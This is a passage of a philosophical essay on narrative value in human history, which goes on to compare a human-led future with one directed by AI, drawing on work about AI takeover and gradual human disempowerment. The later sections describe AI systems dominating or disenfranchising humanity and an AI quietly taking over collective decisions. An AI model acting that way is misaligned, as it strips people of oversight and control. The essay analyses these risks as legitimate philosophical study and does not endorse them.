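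This is a convincing reply to the claim that life has no beginnings, middles or ends, even if some people, like Strawson, take no interest in the story of their lives as a whole. It is less effective against Danto. The noblemen in Prague had an aim, but it wasn't to start a thirty-year war, so they weren't living the story historians tell. Carr allows that a historian's story about a community may be very different from the community's own. He says only the content changes and the form stays the same. But whether later events rewarded an effort or made it pointless is a matter of content.

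### From one harvest to twelve thousand years

A farmer who sows in spring and reaps in autumn takes part in a short story from beginning to end. Nobody takes part in the whole history of a nation, but its later members may continue what earlier ones began, as the builders of Cologne Cathedral did. Carr (2021), in *On being historical*, explains how such links extend beyond a lifetime. He knew his great-grandmother, who was born during the American Civil War and had known her own grandparents, so a single person connects him to people born in the eighteenth century.

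If each link spans seventy-five years, a chain of about 160 acquaintances would connect someone alive today to the first farmers, some 12,000 years ago. The chain is short, but that doesn't make the last 12,000 years a single action. The first farmers wanted food for the following winter. They weren't trying to start a civilisation, and nobody later in the chain was carrying out their plan.

Carr isn't sure that his account of living in history applies to every society. He learned from specialists in the ancient world that the Romans were interested in the past because they thought it was like the present, and that Mayan texts deal with who, what, where and when but never why. People who expect the future to resemble the past may not feel that they are in the middle of a story with a direction.

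His argument therefore implies that human history contains many stories, including that of the campaign against smallpox, but no story of the whole. Mink's point about *Oedipus Rex* and *Antigone* explains why these stories don't automatically combine into one.

However, later events can bear on earlier ones even if nobody lives through both or intends the connection. Early farmers sowed grain from the plants they had managed to harvest, and over many generations this produced wheat that can hardly spread its seed without human help. They domesticated a species without knowing it, and every wheat farmer since has depended on what they did. Historians did not invent this connection, so one can agree with Mink that tellers supply the plot of human history and still hold that they discover many of the relations within it.

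### The same facts told three ways

Suppose three historians agree on everything in the first column of this table and want to tell the story of the last 12,000 years.

| What happened | As progress | As domination | As ecological loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in several regions take up farming | They gain more control over their food | They store grain that others can seize | They start to replace forest and grassland with fields |
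| States and writing appear about 5,000 years ago | People can record what they know | Officials can list taxes, soldiers and slaves | Cities need food and timber from a wider area |
| Europeans settle in the Americas after 1492 | Crops, tools and ideas cross the ocean | Settlers conquer whole peoples and import enslaved Africans | Imported animals and plants drive out native ones |
| Deaths before the age of five fall from over 40 per cent of children in 1800 to about 4 per cent today | Science prevents one of the commonest griefs | Poor countries wait decades for what rich ones have | The population passes 8 billion, and farms cover nearly half of all habitable land |

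The historians disagree about who the story is about and who gains or loses from it. In the first version, the protagonists are mostly inventors and reformers. In the second, they are rulers and the people who resist them. In the third, nearly all the agents are human, but many of the losers are other animals. White could point out that the first version resembles a romance and the third a tragedy, and that nothing in the first column determines which to write.

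Evidence can still count against each of them. If the first historian says that farming soon made people healthier, she has to explain skeletons showing that early farmers in many places were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. If the second says that farming brought kings with it, he has to explain why several thousand years separate the first farms in the Middle East from the first states there. If the third says that farming destroyed a harmony with nature, she has to account for the mammoths, which hunters probably helped to wipe out. These mistakes concern what led to what, which is a large part of any plot, rather than isolated facts.

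Patomäki (2019), in *Mythopoetic imagination as a source of critique and reconstruction*, argues for treating a plot as a hypothesis. People can check whether its elements occurred in the order given and whether the causes it relies on exist. More than one plausible story may pass both checks, so the evidence may narrow the choice without leaving only one.

### A story with no human protagonist

Patomäki writes about big history, which starts with the Big Bang and treats the human past as a late episode. The historian David Christian and his co-authors find a "single thread" in the whole 13.8 billion years, the emergence of more and more complex things. Stars form, then planets, living cells and eventually cities. If this history were compressed into one year, farming would begin about 27 seconds before the end. Humanity is the topic of the last part of this history, but it isn't the protagonist.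 Complexity isn't the protagonist either, because it doesn't act.

Growing complexity isn't obviously good, either. A nuclear missile is far more complex than a spear. Growing complexity also doesn't reward anyone's efforts until there are creatures that make them, and there were none when the first stars formed from hydrogen.

Anyone who wants big history to show that things have gone well must add values to it, and people have added very different ones. Patomäki describes a storyline, common in modern capitalist societies, in which life is an accident in a universe heading for death, competition is natural, and technology and economic growth offer some comfort in the meantime. Patomäki prefers a storyline in which life and culture have a future that people can shape by learning together. What people go on to learn, and whether they survive, will make one of these storylines look more accurate,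 so the choice between them isn't purely a matter of taste.

### Who speaks for everyone

In 1979, the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard described the postmodern attitude as incredulity towards metanarratives, the large stories of progress or emancipation that people have used to justify their knowledge and politics. He later questioned the "we" in such stories. In a story of emancipation, an advanced group says "we" and expects everyone else to join it in time. Until they do, the others are "they", and the story is about them but they have no part in telling it. If they never join, the "we" that was supposed to be humanity is only one part of humanity speaking for the rest. Lyotard thought that events such as Auschwitz and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 had discredited the promises these stories relied on.

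The first of the three historians would face this objection if she wrote that "we" crossed the Atlantic in 1492, because the Taíno people were already in the Caribbean. The usual versions of world history also tend to favour the countries that publish most of them, much as Margalit found with the memory of atrocities. But Lyotard's objection is about who may speak for whom, so it doesn't rule out a history that includes everyone. A historian can write about the Taíno and the Spanish without calling either group "we".

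The philosopher Arran Gare wants to keep grand narratives but change how people hold them. Corsa (2018), in *Grand Narratives, Metamodernism, and Global Ethics*, explains that Gare's narrative would be polyphonic, giving due credit to many perspectives. People would accept it only provisionally and revise it when others raised good objections. Humanity as a whole could be its subject, though plants and animals would also count as agents. Gare's reasons are practical. Like Tollefsen and Gallagher, he thinks shared stories help people act together, and he believes people need a global one to deal with the environmental crisis. Corsa argues that if such a narrative would be as useful as its defenders believe, people morally ought to adopt it.

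This meets part of Lyotard's objection, since no group would have the final word, but it is hard to see how the many voices could form one story. A conservationist who founded a national park and a herder whose family lost its pasture to the park may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether founding it was a rescue or a theft. A narrative that keeps both descriptions is fairer, but it offers less of the guidance it was meant to provide. People may also need such a narrative less than Gare thinks, since governments acted to protect the ozone layer without first agreeing on a story about humanity. Even if a story were very useful, it might still be false.

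Gare, in *The Primordial Role of Stories in Human Self-Creation*, makes the bolder claim that stories are more fundamental than logic and science. Proving this by logic would treat logic as the higher authority, so Gare argues for it by telling a story about how the idea of culture developed from ancient Greece onwards. That is consistent, but it draws a conclusion about human beings in general from a story about Europe, so Lyotard could again ask who "we" are. The conclusion also doesn't free stories from outside checks, just as the fact that arithmetic has a history doesn't change whether 7 × 8 is 56.

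The German historian Jörn Rüsen gives humanity a more modest role. Surovtsev, Syrov and Agafonova (2017) explain in *Humankind and Organisation of Cultural Values and Historical Knowledge* that he thinks the Holocaust destroyed the usual ways of making sense of history. He wants historians to mourn what was lost instead of fitting it into a reassuring story. He also wants them to stop presenting their own people as civilised and others as less than fully human, and he offers the idea of humankind as an alternative. Surovtsev and colleagues add that this idea should be "regulative rather than constitutive", meaning that it should guide how historians tell every story but not supply any story's content.

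A historian of the partition of India could follow this advice by treating Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs as equals with perspectives of their own. She wouldn't have to present partition as a step in humanity's development. This largely avoids Lyotard's problem, but it doesn't give humanity a story, since historians could write a thousand unconnected histories this way.

### What follows from selection

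Every telling is selective, because nobody can include everything that happened in 12,000 years, or even in an afternoon. But a selective account can still be wrong, as a doctor's notes are if they give the wrong blood group, even though they leave out almost everything else about the patient. So the fact that every telling is selective does not show that all tellings are equally accurate, or that no value is real.

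A history can mislead by what it leaves out, even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a history of Manchester's cotton mills describes the machines and the workers in detail but never mentions that enslaved people in America grew most of the cotton. Readers will get a false idea of how the industry worked, so a history that includes the plantations is more accurate. Historians may not be able to rank every pair of tellings this way, because the story of progress and the story of ecological loss may be equally accurate accounts of different things.

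Even if no telling were more accurate than another, some values could still be real. Famines hurt people long before historians described them. But White's view makes moral judgement look like a matter of preference, because the historian chooses a plot and evidence can't show that the choice was wrong. Elgabsi and Gilbert warn that this can lead to moral agnosticism. Robert Doran, whose defence of White they discuss, says that White returns moral judgement to the realm of responsible choice. But it is hard to see what a historian would be responsible for if no choice of plot could be worse than another. If someone wrote the history of the slave trade as a romance with the traders as its heroes, readers would object to his moral judgement of the traders rather than to his taste in plots.

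This argument is a bigger problem for narrative value than for pain, because narrative value depends on how events are related and pain doesn't. If historians invented those relations, they would also be inventing narrative value. But Clarkson used Benezet's book, and the campaign he joined ended the British slave trade, whether or not a historian mentions these connections.

### Judgements that every faithful teller must accept

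A telling of the human story can be called faithful if it contains nothing false and its omissions don't mislead readers. One can then ask which value judgements no faithful teller could reasonably deny, even if some tellers have no reason to mention them.

Many judgements about welfare pass this test. The historian of ecological loss may say nothing about child deaths, but she can't sensibly deny that it was good for children to survive. Some judgements about particular efforts pass too. The historian of domination can point out that some smallpox vaccinators used force, but he can't deny that the campaign achieved its aim or that Jenner's work contributed to its success. Rosati and Velleman could agree on every detail of the story and still disagree about whether this success has any value beyond the lives it saved.

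Verdicts on human history as a whole are much harder to defend. If someone says that modern medicine redeemed the hardships of the first farmers, a faithful historian can answer that the farmers weren't working towards medicine, and that the same 12,000 years also led to nuclear weapons. Both outcomes are part of the history, and the teller chose medicine as the ending. For similar reasons, nobody has to accept that the whole is a triumph or a tragedy.

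The three historians may also disagree about whether fewer child deaths make up for the loss of so many wild animals. That disagreement depends on how much animals matter, not on plot, and people can have it without telling a story.

A judgement that fails the test could still be true, since a careful historian may overlook something important. But those who believe that history as a whole has a good shape need a better reason than being able to tell it that way. They may also have to wait for later events to settle whether it does. If people end hunger in 2200, a historian in 2300 could truthfully write that plant breeders working today had begun the last stage of a very long struggle. On Danto's view of time, that claim is not yet either true or false.

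## What each view implies about a future directed by AI

If hunger ends in 2200, AI systems rather than people may end it. They might breed the crops, plan the harvests and decide how to share the food, while people eat well and spend their time on other things. Nobody would go hungry in either case, but it is less clear whether the long human struggle against famine would have as good an ending as if people had won it themselves.

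### Two equal futures

Two possible versions of the next thousand years have the same number of people, who fare equally well from moment to moment, divide goods equally fairly, and learn the same things by the same dates. In the human-led future, people make the main decisions and discoveries, while in the AI-authored future, AI systems make them and explain them to anyone interested.

The condition about faring equally well applies only to individual moments. If it applied to whole lives, it would rule out from the start that some people's lives are worse because of their stories, as Velleman thinks the lottery winner's is.

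The comparison also leaves out most of what people fear from AI. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways powerful AI systems could disempower people. They could dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them. They could incapacitate people by taking away what they need to build good lives, such as food, shelter and friendship. Or they could disenfranchise humanity, so that it no longer influences the shape of civilisation. People in the AI-authored future live well, so they are not incapacitated, but humanity is largely disenfranchised.

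Domination is harder to exclude. Pettit argues that a master who could interfere with you whenever he liked dominates you even if he never does. Bales thinks that AI systems powerful enough to run the world would plausibly dominate people in this sense. So suppose that people keep a working off switch and courts that can overrule the AI systems, and that each generation votes freely to carry on as before. The voters then make one very important decision but leave nearly all the others to AI.

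Without these additions, it would be easy to mistake a loss of freedom or safety for a loss of narrative value. If a human dictator ruled the world, almost everyone would lose their freedom, but a human would still be shaping history, so humanity would not be disenfranchised on Bales's definition. And if AI systems ruled well for centuries and then let everyone starve, the obvious objection would be to the starvation rather than to any loss of narrative value.

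People who build AI already disagree about handing decisions to it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that executives at rival companies object. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will".

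### Who would lose, and how

On Velleman's view, the AI-authored future can't be worse for humanity, because humanity cannot care about its history in either future. It could be worse for particular people, who can care about their whole lives. Kauppinen's formula shows how. Suppose a cure has a value of 8 and a researcher fully deserves to succeed. If her work contributes 0.5 towards the cure, its narrative value is 0.5 × 8 × 1 = 4. If an AI system does most of the work and she contributes only 0.05, the narrative value falls to 0.4, even if she is just as cheerful.

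The dead need not lose anything, since an AI system's discoveries can still build on their work. The people who lose are mainly those who live after AI systems take over the work, and only those who would otherwise have contributed to something important. A man whose life centres on his children and his choir may lose very little.

Carr's "we" could survive in the AI-authored future, since people could go on saying "we" and doing things together, such as holding festivals and mourning their dead. But they would watch the main events rather than take part in them, like the people who watched the Moon landing on television. If this is a loss, the members bear it, because a subject as thin as Carr's has no obvious good of its own.

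Knutzen could hold that the future directed by AI is worse without being worse for anyone. If AI systems do all the science but don't care about it, and the people who care about it do none, the history has the same defect as one in which conscripts do all the science.

Atomists who think that only pleasure is good for people will find no difference between the futures. Rosati can find a difference without appealing to narrative, because people in the human-led future achieve more. So a preference for the human-led future is weak evidence of narrative value.

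A better test would make the achievements equal too. Suppose that people in the AI-authored future climb mountains, compose symphonies and solve puzzles as hard as any in physics, but no one's achievements help later people achieve anything. Many people might then stop minding whether humans or AIs do the physics. Those who still think something is missing may be responding to the lack of connection between one generation's efforts and the next's successes, which is much closer to what Velleman and Adams have in mind.

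For Mink and White, much would depend on who told the story. A historian in the year 3000 could describe the AI-directed future as the triumph of a species that built its own helpers, or as the decline of a species that let its helpers run its affairs. Both accounts might be faithful to the facts, provided that neither credited people with discoveries that AI had made.

### If humanity was never the author

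Someone who laments that humanity would lose authorship of its own story faces a simple objection:

1. Humanity as a whole does not make decisions, even when people run everything.
2. Only something that makes decisions can be the author of its history.
3. So humanity is not the author of its history in the human-led future.
4. Therefore, the AI-authored future takes no authorship from humanity.

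Humanity can't lose an authorship it has never had. Collins's argument that unorganised groups can't decide anything supports the premise that humanity has never had it, and a world state could at most make that premise false from the state's founding onwards. The objection therefore works against anyone who means literally that humanity would lose its authorship.

But many people can each author a small part of history without anyone authoring the whole. Singers have changed the words and tune of the ballad "Barbara Allen" for more than three hundred years, most of them without thinking of themselves as its authors. If machines made every change from now on, singers would lose their part in making the song, even though it never had a single composer. Co-authors can lose their share in a work, and MacIntyre says that people are at most co-authors even of their own lives.

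*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues 2025) explains how people could lose this scattered influence without anyone seizing power. People influence society explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because economies, states and cultures can't function without them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of total spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Firms therefore have to make things that people want and pay people to help make them.

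If AI systems can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers have less influence over what it produces. Governments that can tax AI profits have less need to please citizens whose labour they once depended on. AI systems also write more of the songs and news, and may eventually become much of the audience. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People may even stop learning skills that they expect AI to make useless, which speeds up the process.

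This account shows that scattered influence can disappear, but not that narrative value disappears with it. The fleas that spread the Black Death greatly influenced European history, but nobody thinks this gave them better lives. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit influence more important than explicit influence, but implicit influence is less like authorship. A woman who buys coffee every morning affects what farmers plant, but she is only trying to wake up. If her purchases stopped mattering, she might be in danger, because nobody would need to please her, but none of her efforts would have gone unrewarded.

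Implicit influence matters to narrative mainly because it gives deliberate efforts a chance of success. In the early 1790s, perhaps 300,000 people in Britain gave up sugar grown by enslaved workers. They could put pressure on the planters only because the planters needed customers. In an economy that hardly depended on people, their boycott would have had little effect. In the AI-authored future, where justice is as secure as in the human-led one, AI systems might have ended the slave trade before anyone thought of a boycott. That would have been far better for the captives, but it would have left campaigners with nothing to do, just as the lottery win makes the politician's years of work unnecessary.

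People in the AI-authored future might have no less influence of this kind than most people had in the past. A peasant in 1300, for example, could rarely change anything beyond her village. A defender of the objection can point this out, but the relevant comparison is with the human-led future. If education and wealth spread in that future, many more people than ever before could help to bring about something they had worked for. They would not have this chance in the AI-authored future.

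### Losing power peacefully

Kulveit and colleagues fear that economies and states which no longer need people will stop serving them. Most of their worries have nothing to do with narrative. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and land, or live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Unlike Velleman's cow, these people could still care about how their lives were going as a whole.

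In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have new materials and larger audiences, and ties between tribes are stronger, but modern states have pushed the cultures to the margins. They write that a similar future for human culture as a whole is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be less able to stop culture from developing in harmful ways.

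Some people have replied that a peaceful loss of relative power could even be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats still lived comfortably, and most other people eventually gained. Property rights might protect people in a world with powerful AI, as they now protect retired people who live on their savings. AI systems might also have interests that deserve consideration, in which case people could let them pursue their own goals, as parents let their children do.

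Others doubt that the law would hold, since a law passed by chimpanzees wouldn't have kept people out of their forests. AI systems might also end up owning nearly everything if they invested better than people. These worries are serious, but they concern safety and welfare, which are the same in both futures.

The comparison with the aristocracy is less reassuring about narrative. The aristocrats lost power to people who had wanted it and struggled for it. In 1867, many working men in British towns gained the vote, which partly vindicated the Chartists, some of whom had gone to prison for demanding it. If AI systems have no experiences and care about nothing, nobody's struggle succeeds when power passes to them.

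If AI systems have lives that can go well, people might be more like parents whose children outdo them, and few parents regard that as a tragedy. Bales accepts that AI systems with moral status might justly hold most of the influence in a society they shared with people, but he adds that this doesn't mean people should want to create such a society.

Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) rejects a much more extreme position, which she attributes to the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis. Davis suggests that creating successors might itself fulfil humanity's purpose, even if human beings then disappeared. Every earlier generation would then have had a part in a grand success, but only if they had been working towards it. The first farmers never sought this success, and it would end their line, so it is hard to see how it could make their efforts more worthwhile.

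### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have already faced a small version of the AI-authored future. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 major results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many problems. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's paper horribly written and its central construction "alien craziness". But she could also feel vindicated, because she had never doubted the conjecture, even though many of her colleagues had.

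In some ways Moshkovitz resembles Wegener, who was right about the continents before other people found the decisive evidence. The proof also rewards her work only if that work contributed to it, which may be impossible to find out. Moshkovitz complained that the proof's citations were often irrelevant. The model had presumably learned from papers in her field, so she may have helped in a way nobody can trace.

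People do not always play so small a part. In three papers from November 2026, the authors describe quite different ways of working with AI:

- The ideas in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) came out of discussions between its authors and ChatGPT-6 Astra.
- For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered a first algorithm and a result about how hard the problem is. The authors then simplified both, replaced part of the method and wrote the paper.
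- Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song state that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas of their paper, with minimal intellectual input from them. They then checked, simplified and clarified the result.

The paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song makes a good test because people have long worked on its problem. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka published a method for finding one in 1926, while helping to plan an electricity network in Moravia. Later researchers found faster methods. As Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the best one that didn't rely on random choices came close to linear time, in which the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. Its running time exceeded linear by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for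 any network anyone could build. The paper's new algorithm removes that factor.

So the result probably won't save anyone much time or money. Most of its value lies in settling a question that people had worked on for decades, and Knutzen thinks progress can have this kind of value apart from any gain in welfare. Whether AI advances, completes or ends the project of science depends on who must make the discoveries, and who must understand them, for science to reach its goal.

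If the goal is for people to understand, the spanning-tree paper advances the project, because its authors turned the model's ideas into something other people can follow. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had advanced the project much less by 7 October, when hardly anyone understood the proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, predicts that people will in time read the new proofs, correct them where necessary and write enlightening versions. That would give mathematicians a lot to do. But Gasarch also reports that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one, so AI may take over much of the explaining as well.

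If the goal is only for someone to find the answers, AI systems can finish the project on humanity's behalf. A completed science would then be equally good whoever completed it, and people would run out of unfinished business sooner. This view fits Knutzen's remark that someone who can't help with a project may still want others to complete it. It fits less well with the idea that the history of science has value because people did the work and cared about it.

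If the goal is for people to make the discoveries, each result that AI reaches first ends part of the project without completing it. If a helicopter lands on an unclimbed summit when a climber is close to it, she can still finish her climb, but she can't be the first to reach the top. Mathematicians can likewise look for a better proof after AI has found one. Moshkovitz thinks a proof with a more natural construction may exist, and finding it would be an achievement, though not the one she had hoped for.

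Unlike a theory found in an alien library, these AI results depend on earlier human work. People built the models and, as far as anyone can tell, the models learned mathematics largely from what people had written. Borůvka's work is part of the history of the new algorithm, so the new results may add to the significance of a century of human effort. They offer less to a student starting out today, who may never get the chance to be the first to solve an important problem. If hundreds of answers arrive at once, mathematics also loses some of what might make small steps more meaningful than what Masny calls one giant leap.

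### Whether AI systems could be part of the "we"

A student might lose less if she could say that "we" made the AI's discoveries. People readily say this when AI is only a tool, just as they credit Galileo with discovering Jupiter's moons even though he needed a telescope. But a model that supplies the main ideas of a proof is hard to regard as only a tool.

An AI system might be an ally rather than a tool. The Marquis de Lafayette was French, but Americans count him as a hero of their revolution because he took up their cause as his own. Whether an AI system could be an ally in this way depends on what membership in a "we" requires. On Zahavi's view, a member has to experience herself as "one of us", so a system without experiences could never join. Finneron-Burns would exclude AI systems from humanity even if they had experiences, because her definition requires human bodies. They might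 still join a wider "we" that included human beings, as Lafayette fought alongside Americans before any of them regarded him as a fellow citizen.

Group agents are easier to join, because Pettit requires only that members intentionally play their parts. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a conference in Oxford, considered whether AI systems could be members, and one speaker asked whether a group of people and AI systems could be blameworthy. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect society. He tentatively argues that some AI systems, like companies, might be responsible for what they do and hold limited rights. A stronger moral status would require consciousness, which he considers very hypothetical in AI systems.

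This suggests that the loss of narrative value would be greatest if AI systems were more than a tool like a telescope but less than an ally like Lafayette. If they are tools, the achievements still belong to the people who use them. If they can share and care about people's aims, people may be able to share the achievements with them. But if they are capable enough to deserve most of the credit and can't care about the project, their successes don't belong to people or to anyone else who was trying to succeed.

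### Whether AI could make humanity a group agent

AI might also give humanity a kind of authorship it has never had. Humanity fails to be a group agent partly because it can't notice and resolve contradictions among its members' judgements. Suppose an AI system regularly asked everyone alive what they thought about climate change. It might find that majority views on fuel prices contradicted majority views on global warming. It could explain the conflict to each person in their own language, describe ways to resolve it, and ask everyone to vote again. This would be Pettit's straw vote with billions of members. If people accepted the result and an authorised voice announced it, living humanity would have much of what a group agent needs, though the dead would still have no part in it.

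So humanity could have more authorship of a future full of AI systems than of one in which separate governments improvised without them. This would depend largely on how much people delegated. Bales notes that people could make a plan for AI systems to carry out even after humanity was gone, and that in a sense humanity would then still be directing civilisation. At the other extreme, according to Teslo, the writer Scott Alexander suggests asking a fully trustworthy AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Similarly, a couple who tell a builder to build whatever he thinks best, instead of giving him detailed drawings, have chosen a builder but haven't designed their house.

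Even an AI system that only made people's judgements consistent could take over their decisions without anyone noticing. There is more than one way to resolve a contradiction like the one in the three governments' votes about the asteroid. The governments still make the decision if the AI system points out the contradiction and they choose which judgement to give up. But if the system chooses for them, it has decided whether to launch, even if it counted their votes accurately.
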